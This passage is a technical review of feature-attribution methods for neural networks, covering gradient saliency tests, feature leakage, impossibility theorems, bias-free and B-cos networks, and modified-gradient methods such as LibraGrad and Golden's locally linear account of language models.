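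Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the data surface. Networks with little regularisation were more sensitive to noise off the surface than to noise along it. As regularisation increased, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most recognisable at intermediate strengths, and the pattern was similar for slope penalties, training with noise and adversarial training.

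To measure how recognisable a gradient was, they compared it with the log-density gradient from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. This comparison is only partly about classification. For equally common classes,

∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(y|x) + ∇log p(x),

and only the first term on the right bears on the choice between classes. The other term is the same for every class, like the slope of g, and describes what makes any image typical of the dataset. A classifier could therefore do well on this measure because its gradient resembles natural images in general. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model is only an approximate stand-in for an ideal classifier.

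Another of their experiments gives better evidence about what a classifier relies on. They added a letter "A", which carried no information about the class, to MNIST images and put noise on either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to it. The adversarially trained network's gradients also looked recognisable. But it is a different classifier, so its clear gradients do not explain an ordinary network's decisions.

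### Whether a classifier needs the pixels with large gradients

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested directly whether pixels with large gradients carry more of the information that a classifier needs. Their test, DiffROAR, extends remove-and-retrain:

1. Train a classifier and rank the pixel values of each image by the size of their derivatives for the predicted class's logit.
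2. Make one version of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image's pixel values and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with zeros everywhere else.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each version and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top ones.

A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average, and a useful one gives a positive difference. Shah and colleagues used four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes), and averaged each result over five runs.

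| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SVHN | Positive | Positive, and larger |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Near zero for most k | Positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

In the two ordinary ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were thus more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Adversarial training raised the difference by 10 to 30 percentage points on SVHN when 10% of the pixels were kept. Allowing larger changes during adversarial training increased it further on all four datasets.

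The sign of the difference depends on the architecture. With 20% of the pixels kept, the difference was about −5 points for an ordinary DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception V3 and 1 for VGG-11. Adversarial training raised the difference to roughly 15 points. The advantage of robust networks is therefore better established than the claim that ordinary gradients are worse than random. Gradients of the loss gave the same pattern as logit gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. Since adding g to the logits does not change the loss, the softmax argument does not explain these failures.

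As in remove-and-retrain, the new network may use different features from the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the test is uninformative if every pixel carries the same information. Without retraining, however, the results were inconsistent across designs, possibly because masked images are so unlike the networks' training images.

### Feature leakage

To avoid retraining, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels were relevant. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains the same patterned square in every image. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and replacing the square with zeros changed almost none of the predictions.

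The gradients of the ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, because the gradient for one image highlights places where the relevant features appear in other images. Ordinary networks also showed leakage with integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and even occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures how the output changes.

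A simpler dataset shows how this happens. Each input has ten coordinates, one of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are zero. The function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly, and its slope is 1 in all five coordinates, whichever one holds the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer can converge to a solution with equal gradients on all five. In their experiments, ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units did have such gradients.

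Adversarial training rules out the simple sum if each coordinate may change by up to 0.35. The total can then change by 1.75, which is enough to reverse its sign. A function that ignores small values is safe:

f(x) = Σᵢ₌₁⁵ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)].

If x₁ is 1 and the others are 0, the worst permitted change lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.3, which is still positive. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for the others. The adversarially trained network of Shah and colleagues likewise highlighted only the coordinate with the signal. In this example, the gates that remove the leakage depend on biases, so they also add a constant part of −0.35, which the simple sum doesn't have.

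The gradient still measures sensitivity correctly when there is leakage. In the simple sum, changing any of the five coordinates would change the score, and adding digit-like strokes to the patterned block of a BlockMNIST image could affect an ordinary network's output. Shah and colleagues agree that this is natural in hindsight but warn that users could mistake the highlighted square for a reason behind the prediction. Gradient×input would avoid the error in the simple sum because the other four coordinates are zero, but not necessarily in BlockMNIST, where the square contains nonzero pixels.

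These experiments show that a classifier can have a large gradient in a part of an image that it does not rely on for its prediction. They used fully connected and convolutional networks, so they do not show how common leakage is in today's vision transformers.

### Randomising the network

A weaker requirement is that an explanation depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network. If the saliency map hardly changes, it cannot help anyone find errors in what the network has learned. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. According to a review by Wang and colleagues, the comparisons used rank correlation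 and two measures of visual similarity.

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass, produced maps that hardly depended on the network's parameters. Plain gradients passed both tests. Shah and colleagues list gradient×input and integrated gradients among the methods that had proved unreliable on images in earlier checks. Gradient×input assigns zero to the black background of an MNIST digit, so the digit's outline remains visible in the map even when the network is random.

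Passing the test is not strong evidence that a map shows what the classifier relies on. A map drawn by a random number generator seeded with the weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing. Plain gradients also generally passed, even though the gradients on BlockMNIST leaked.

Failing the test can be hard to interpret too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. Its modified tests use images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that its checks give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

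*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Randomising the weights changed HiT's saliency maps considerably, which the paper takes as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model relies on. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the highlighted regions.

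### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user who sees only the attributions can work out how the model responds to changes near the input. Their main theorem covers methods that are linear and complete relative to a baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features.

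With a single feature, the argument takes two functions:

f(x) = x and h(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The functions f and h are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 for both. But increasing x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers h to 0.9. We therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether increasing x would raise the score.

The general theorem needs two assumptions:

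- The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a black image usually does.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with different piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy this.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish models whose output rises near the input from models whose output falls. In the worst case, the probability of recognising a rising model plus the probability of recognising a falling one is at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

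The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It correctly gives 1 and −1 for the two functions above. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. As stated, their result uses one step size for a whole class of models. This requires a limit on how quickly the slopes can change, like the limit Günther and colleagues needed to make gradients informative.

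The main theorem is about the worst model in a large class, so attributions could still work for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients. For 25 to 50% of these polynomials, a complete and linear attribution differed in sign from the slope. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all cases, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting the effects. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images they were also close to guessing.

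The image results are harder to interpret because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature, and one pixel usually has very little effect. Smaller changes sometimes left the output identical within the computer's numerical precision. The results are a good reason not to read a map pixel by pixel, but the experiment did not test whether a map identifies an important region.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. It reports a proof verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. In the bank's data, 0.1·income always equals 0.25·taxes, so one model can use income and ignore taxes while an equally accurate one does the opposite. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. But this does not prevent us from reporting which of the two features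 a given model uses.

In practice, attribution methods often disagree about the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. According to the survey, asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running the model to find out.

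Suppose the question is whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output. One can vary the watermark at random, run the classifier each time and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, a user who varies the feature over a range δ with n random trials will detect an effect of size ε with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

according to Bilodeau and colleagues, and will never report an effect where there is none. With L = 1, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, 22 trials give a probability of 90%. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability when the pixels change by 5%.

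The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method cannot explore every possible change to a photograph. It can still test a few chosen changes, such as fading the whole watermark by a single adjustable amount. A gradient map may help choose which regions to test, and the classifier's output on the changed images shows whether those regions matter.

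## Networks and modified gradients that make a linear account complete

For a ReLU network, gradient×input attributions add up to the score minus its constant part. They can be made complete, so that they add up to the full score, either by building a network with no constant part or by keeping the network and changing the backward pass. But completeness doesn't guarantee that similar images get similar explanations, or that an explanation shows how the score responds when the image changes, and users may also want these properties.

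### Classifiers without biases

Without bias parameters, the linear part of a ReLU network is its whole score. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves that gradient×input then also equals integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. Scaling the input by a positive number cannot change the sign of any ReLU's input, so each one stays on or off. The gradient is therefore the same along the whole line from the zero image to x, apart from the starting point, and its average along the line is the gradient at x. A single backward pass is thus enough to compute integrated gradients exactly.

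Without its biases, the two-unit network becomes

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 0.5) the score is 2.5 and the slope is (1, 3), so gradient×input gives 1 and 1.5, which add up to the score. Doubling the input doubles the score to 5, as the slope predicts. Raising x₂ by 1 instead switches the second unit off, so the score is 5 rather than the 5.5 the slope predicts. The explanation is complete at both points, but it predicts only the first change correctly.

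The experiments on ImageNet compared networks trained with and without biases:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases (%) | Top-5 accuracy without (%) | Gap between gradient×input and integrated gradients, with biases (%) | Same gap, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8 | 0.0 |

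The gap is the mean absolute relative difference between the two attributions. What remains of it without biases comes from approximating the integral numerically.

Removing the biases made good attributions faster to compute but not better. One test blurred the least important pixels first and measured how high the class logit stayed. Integrated gradients scored 7.57 on the ordinary AlexNet, using 128 gradient computations. Gradient×input scored 7.38 on the bias-free AlexNet, using only one. The plain gradient scored 3.87 on the bias-free network, about the same as a random map. Speed matters most when attributions are part of the training loss, for example to discourage a network from using certain features. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training with a sampling method of comparable quality would take about 130 times as long.

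The regions are cones, but nothing in the proof makes them wider, so their sides may be very close to the image. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for pairs of images with the same predicted class and the same activation pattern. They found many such pairs in networks with 30 units and only about 30% accuracy, a few in networks with around 80% accuracy, and none in networks with over 90% accuracy. They value these pairs because every mixture of the two images must also get the same class. This also holds for networks with biases, since regions are convex and the gap between two logits is affine within each region.

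### What a network cannot do without biases

Scaling an image cannot change which class a bias-free network ranks first. Geng and colleagues tested this by multiplying ImageNet images by smaller and smaller numbers:

| Multiplier | ResNet-50 with biases, accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 without biases, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.37 | 73.82 |
| 0.25 | 66.72 | 73.82 |
| 0.1 | 47.27 | 73.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 73.82 |

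The bias-free network lost 1.55 percentage points at full contrast and no more as contrast was reduced. Ordinary networks can learn much of this tolerance if the training set includes scaled images. Geng and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained this way roughly matched the bias-free ones for multipliers between 0.25 and 0.01, but still did poorly below 0.01.

Dimming the image does change the probabilities. With two classes and a logit gap of 5, the winner has a probability of 99.3%. At a tenth of the brightness, the gap is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. At zero brightness, every logit is zero and all classes are equally likely, which Geng and colleagues describe as a form of fairness. Ignoring overall brightness does little harm for photographs of objects. But if black is 0, a bias-free network cannot put a plain white image and a plain grey one in different classes, which matters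 in some tasks where the class depends on brightness.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, worked out what else becomes inexpressible. With one hidden layer, each unit can be rewritten using

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

Adding up the units gives a linear function plus a function that has the same value at x and −x. An odd function, one with f(−x) = −f(x), has no room for the second term, so the only odd functions such a network can compute are linear. More layers help. The function

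ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂))

is odd but not linear, and a bias-free network with two hidden layers can compute it. No number of layers removes the scaling constraint, however. With a single input, every bias-free network consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The plateau function from the discussion of regularisation, which is flat on both sides of a steep middle section, is therefore out of reach at any depth.

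Zhang and colleagues also prove that bias-free networks with one hidden layer can learn exactly as linear networks do when the data is symmetric, meaning that x and −x are equally common and have opposite targets. Pixel values between 0 and 1 don't meet this condition, which may be part of why image classifiers lose so little accuracy without biases.

An input that is constant across the data can also act as an unnoticed bias. Suppose the corner pixels of every digit image are black, and black is stored as −1. A bias-free network can multiply a corner pixel by a weight to produce any constant. Gradient×input would still add up to the score, but it would attribute to the corner pixels a part of the score that is the same for every image with the same gates.

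### Denoisers

The constant part can visibly damage the output of networks that remove noise from images. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019) wrote the output of a ReLU denoiser as A(y)·y + b(y), where y is the noisy image, A(y) is a matrix of slopes and b(y), which they call the net bias, is the constant part for each output pixel. They trained networks on different ranges of noise and measured b(y) inside and outside each range.

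At noise levels within the training range, the constant part was small and the linear part did most of the denoising. Outside that range, the constant part grew very rapidly and the networks removed much less noise than the images contained. In one example, the training noise had a standard deviation of at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ordinary network did poorly on an image with a noise standard deviation of 90, while the same architecture without biases performed at state-of-the-art levels. The pattern was the same for all four architectures tested.

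Scaling explains how a bias-free network can remove noise at levels outside its training range. Dividing the image with noise of 90 by nine gives an image with a ninth of the contrast and noise of 10, which is within the training range. The network's output for the original must be exactly nine times its output for this faint version, so if it denoises faint images well, it also denoises the original well. An ordinary network does not have to follow this scaling rule. The experiment is good evidence that biases cause the failure, but because removing them also imposes the scaling rule, the experiment does not show that a large constant part is harmful in itself.

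Without the constant part, each output pixel is exactly a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, with the weights given by one row of A(y). In the examples Mohan and colleagues show, the weights add up to one and spread over uniform areas without crossing edges. As the noise increases, they cover a larger area. The matrix also discards most directions of variation in the image, and the number it keeps falls roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level.

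These filters describe how the network computed a particular output. They predict the effect of making the whole noisy image brighter or darker by any factor. They may not predict the effect of other changes, because the filters depend on the image. For example, moving an edge by a few pixels would change the filters' weights as well as the pixels they multiply.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks have no biases either, but they also change the linear operation inside each unit. The design appears in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. For a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

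|cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · (w·x),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, the output shrinks when the input points in a different direction from the weights. The output can never be larger than the length of x, and it reaches that size only if x lies along w. Training a network of such units to give high scores therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

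To explain an output, one treats the cosine factor as a fixed number. Each layer then becomes a matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives a single input-dependent matrix W(x) with f(x) = W(x)·x. The rows of W(x) look like recognisable parts of the object because training aligns the weights with the image. The B-cos paper reports ImageNet accuracy similar to ordinary versions of the same architectures, including vision transformers, and strong results when the explanations were used to locate a class within a grid of photographs.

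However, W(x) is not the slope, because the cosine also changes with x. For example, a single unit with B = 2 and w = (1, 0) computes x₁·|x₁|/‖x‖, which is 1.8 at (3, 4).

| Account at (3, 4) | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Contributions | Sum | Predicted change if x₂ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen cosine | (0.6, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Exact gradient | (0.98, −0.29) | (2.95, −1.15) | 1.8 | −0.29 |

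The true change is −0.26. Both accounts are complete, since doubling the input doubles the output. But in the frozen account, x₂ is irrelevant, even though raising it turns the input away from the weights and lowers the output. This is defensible as a description of where the output's content came from, but it is a poor guide to the effect of changing x₂.

Gradient×input gives no credit to inputs that are zero, so the networks also encode each colour value r as the pair r and 1 − r, which lets black pixels receive credit. Giving r and 1 − r the same weight adds a constant, whatever the colour. So although W(x) has no intercept in the six encoded channels, the same computation can have one in the original three.

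### Freezing one factor of a product

Other methods leave the network as it is and change only the gradient. They rely on the same trick as B-cos explanations, which is to write an operation as a product and treat one factor as a constant. The simplest example is f(x) = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), where the score is 6:

| Treatment | Slope | Attributions | Sum | Predicted change if both inputs rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
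| Exact gradient | (3, 2) | (6, 6) | 12 | 5 |
| Freeze x₁ | (0, 2) | (0, 6) | 6 | 2 |
| Halve both slopes | (1.5, 1) | (3, 3) | 6 | 2.5 |

The true change is 6, because the new score is 3 × 4 = 12. The exact gradient predicts this change most accurately, although its attributions add up to twice the score. The two modified gradients are complete, but they attribute the score to different inputs, and completeness makes their predictions worse here, with both underestimating the change by more than half.

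Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this idea to language models. Such a model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector and computes an output vector, from which it predicts the next token. Golden froze three things during the backward pass:

- In RMSNorm, he froze the divisor, so that normalisation became multiplication by a constant.
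- In attention, he froze the weights that determine how much each token draws from the others. The values that it draws stayed variable.
- In SwiGLU, an activation that multiplies two functions of the same input, he froze the factor that contains the nonlinearity.

The remaining layers have no biases in many open-weight models, so the output becomes

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ,

with one matrix for each token. Golden tested the equation on several families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the standard deviation of the reconstruction error was about a millionth of that of the output in 32-bit arithmetic, and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary derivatives did not reproduce the output.

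The error depends on numerical precision, as expected, because the equation is algebraically exact. The match confirms that the program froze the right terms, but not that these matrices are the right explanation. In SwiGLU, Golden could instead have frozen the linear factor and part of the nonlinear one, and the reproduction would have been equally exact.

Unlike the affine pieces of a ReLU network, the matrices in Golden's equation apply at one input only. He expects them to be extremely different even a short distance away, because the function is highly curved. He considers this less important for language models, whose inputs are a discrete set of token vectors, but replacing a token also changes the input, usually by a large amount. If "Oakland" replaces "Marin", the attention weights and divisors change too, so even the matrices for the unchanged words become different, and the equation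 for the first prompt cannot predict the output for the second.

The matrices may still be useful for generating hypotheses. Most of their effect comes from a few directions, and some of these correspond to tokens such as "Golden", "bridge" and "highway". In another experiment, Golden took a matrix from the middle of a model that was processing "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into other prompts. One model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". These pilot results, with a single example for each of three models, suggest that the matrix contains something about the concept. They don't show that it predicts how the original model responds to a changed prompt.

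### LibraGrad

LibraGrad, by Mehri and colleagues, uses similar rules for vision transformers. It freezes attention weights, the divisors of LayerNorm and the gates of activations such as GELU. For SwiGLU, it halves the gradient through each branch, while Golden's method sends the full gradient through one branch. The two methods can therefore produce different but equally complete attributions for the same network.

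With these rules, pixel and bias attributions add up to the score, and the average completeness error on the seven transformers mentioned earlier falls to 0.0. Mehri and colleagues also tested the maps in two other ways. A deletion test covered the highest-ranked parts of each image first and measured how quickly the prediction failed. A segmentation test compared the maps with the outlines of objects. Higher is better in both:

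| Map | Deletion, ordinary gradients | Deletion, LibraGrad | Segmentation, ordinary gradients | Segmentation, LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| AttCAT | 43.4 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 62.4 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |
| Random | 25.4 | – | 38.3 | – |

AttCAT combines gradients with attention weights, and FullGrad+ adds up bias entries and activity attributions from every layer.

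These are large gains, and the segmentation score of ordinary gradient×input was barely above chance. The averages all improved, but some individual scores fell, although Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. For one network, the segmentation score of a Grad-CAM variant fell from 60.3 to 46.7. On an X-ray dataset, the deletion score of gradient×input fell from 25.5 to 21.6.

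Completeness itself is also unlikely to have produced the gains. FullGrad+ counts the same evidence again at every layer, so its attributions do not sum to the score even with LibraGrad. AttCAT's attributions do not sum to the score either, yet it did almost as well in the deletion test. The gains more likely arose because the rules stop LayerNorm from cancelling useful attributions.

The deletion test gives some evidence that the maps predict the effect of large changes, because it measures how the model responds when regions are covered. It tests the order of the regions, not the size of each effect. Freezing the attention weights leaves out any influence a patch has by redirecting attention, although covering the patch can change those weights. None of the reported measures tests whether the map stays similar when the image changes slightly.

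### Soft gates

Completeness is not the aim of every modified gradient. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, tries to make the gradient more stable by softening the gates. The forward pass of the ReLU network stays the same. In the backward pass, a unit that receives the number z gets a gate of

1/(1 + exp(−z/0.3))

instead of 0 or 1. A unit that is barely on and one that is barely off both have a gate close to 0.5, so a small step across a border changes little. Satkiewicz calls the resulting map an excitation pullback. The soft gate is also the derivative of a SoftPlus function, so the method combines a SoftPlus backward pass with a ReLU forward pass.

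The effect appears in the two-unit network with its original biases, where two points on opposite sides of a border both have a score of 0.05.

| Input | Exact slope | Slope with soft gates |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.25) | (1, 3) | (0.11, 2.05) |
| (0.7, 0.25) | (−1, 1) | (−0.04, 1.88) |

The soft version hardly changes. It also better predicts the step from the first point to the second, giving a fall of 0.01 instead of 0.1. But at the first point, raising x₂ by 0.1 increases the score by 0.3, as the exact slope predicts, while the soft version predicts only 0.21. The account is also incomplete, because all the terms with soft gates, including the biases, add up to 0.035 at the first point instead of 0.05.

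Satkiewicz makes the stronger claim that the pullbacks reveal a simpler model inside the network. He conjectures that, for each input, a stable set of important paths through strongly activated units emerges early in training. If so, the ordinary gates would be a noisy version of this set, and the soft gates would approximate it better.

The evidence for this is visual. On three networks trained on ImageNet, he compared pullbacks with ordinary gradients and then changed photographs step by step in the direction of each map. The pullbacks produced recognisable features of the target class, whereas the features from ordinary gradients were barely visible. The results looked similar across the three networks and a range of gate settings. They were harder to obtain with newer weights for ResNet-50, and the method does not extend easily to networks with attention.

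One early reader objected that striking pictures, such as those from guided backpropagation, had misled researchers before. The defence of the pullbacks is that they follow from a theory of what the network computes, but that theory is still a conjecture. Recognisable pictures would also be likely if soft gates only filtered out fine detail. Satkiewicz does not report how the pullbacks change when the weights are random, or how much the class score rises along them compared with a gradient step of the same length. Either measurement would be more informative than more pictures.

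### Splitting a network into two monotone ones

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks, f = g − h. Both g and h have only non-negative weights, so raising any input can raise their outputs but never lower them. The method separates the positive and negative weights of each layer and uses the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

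For the two-unit network, this gives

g(x) = 2·max(x₁ + x₂, 1) + x₂ + 1

h(x) = max(x₁ + 0.5, x₂) + 2.

At (1, 0.5), g is 4.5 and h is 3.5, and their difference is the score of 1. The slopes of g and h are (2, 3) and (1, 0), so the split shows that x₁ counts both for and against the class. At (0, 0.75), both units are off and the ordinary gradient is zero, but g and h each have a slope of (0, 1), so the split still shows an effect of x₂ that is missing from the ordinary gradient.

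Both functions are also convex, meaning that they curve only upwards. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slopes of g and h at an input give a lower bound on each function after a change of any size. These bounds do not give a lower bound on f, because h may exceed its own.

The split is not unique either. Adding 5x₁ to both g and h leaves f unchanged and keeps both functions monotone and convex, but it makes x₁ look much more important in each. Adding the same function to every logit causes a similar problem. A map based on g alone therefore depends on the procedure that produced the split as well as on the classifier.

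In deep networks, non-negative weights prevent positive and negative terms from cancelling, so the numbers become enormous. To address this, Zimmermann and Loho shift and rescale the activations, subtract part of the gradient at each layer and use the original network's gates in the backward pass. The difference between the two streams' outputs is still the original score, but the maps no longer show the exact slopes of g or h. SplitCAM multiplies these modified gradients by activations, and SplitLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score backwards by fixed rules.

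They tested the maps on VGG-16 with photographs from ImageNet-S, which includes the outlines of objects. The table gives a selection of the results:

| Map | Highest point lies on the object (higher is better) | Removal test (lower is better) | Sensitivity to small image changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 0.836 | 2.73 | 1.01 |
| SplitCAM, layer 26 | 0.938 | 4.71 | 0.46 |
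| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.871 | 5.17 | 0.28 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Guided backpropagation, layer 5 | 0.887 | 3.45 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.458 | 3.57 | – |

A different version of the new method is best in each column. The gain over LayerCAM in the removal test was small, and LayerCAM did better on a separate pixel-flipping test. SplitLRP was the most stable map tested, but it did worse than a random map in the removal test, as did the version of SplitCAM that was best at pointing to the object.
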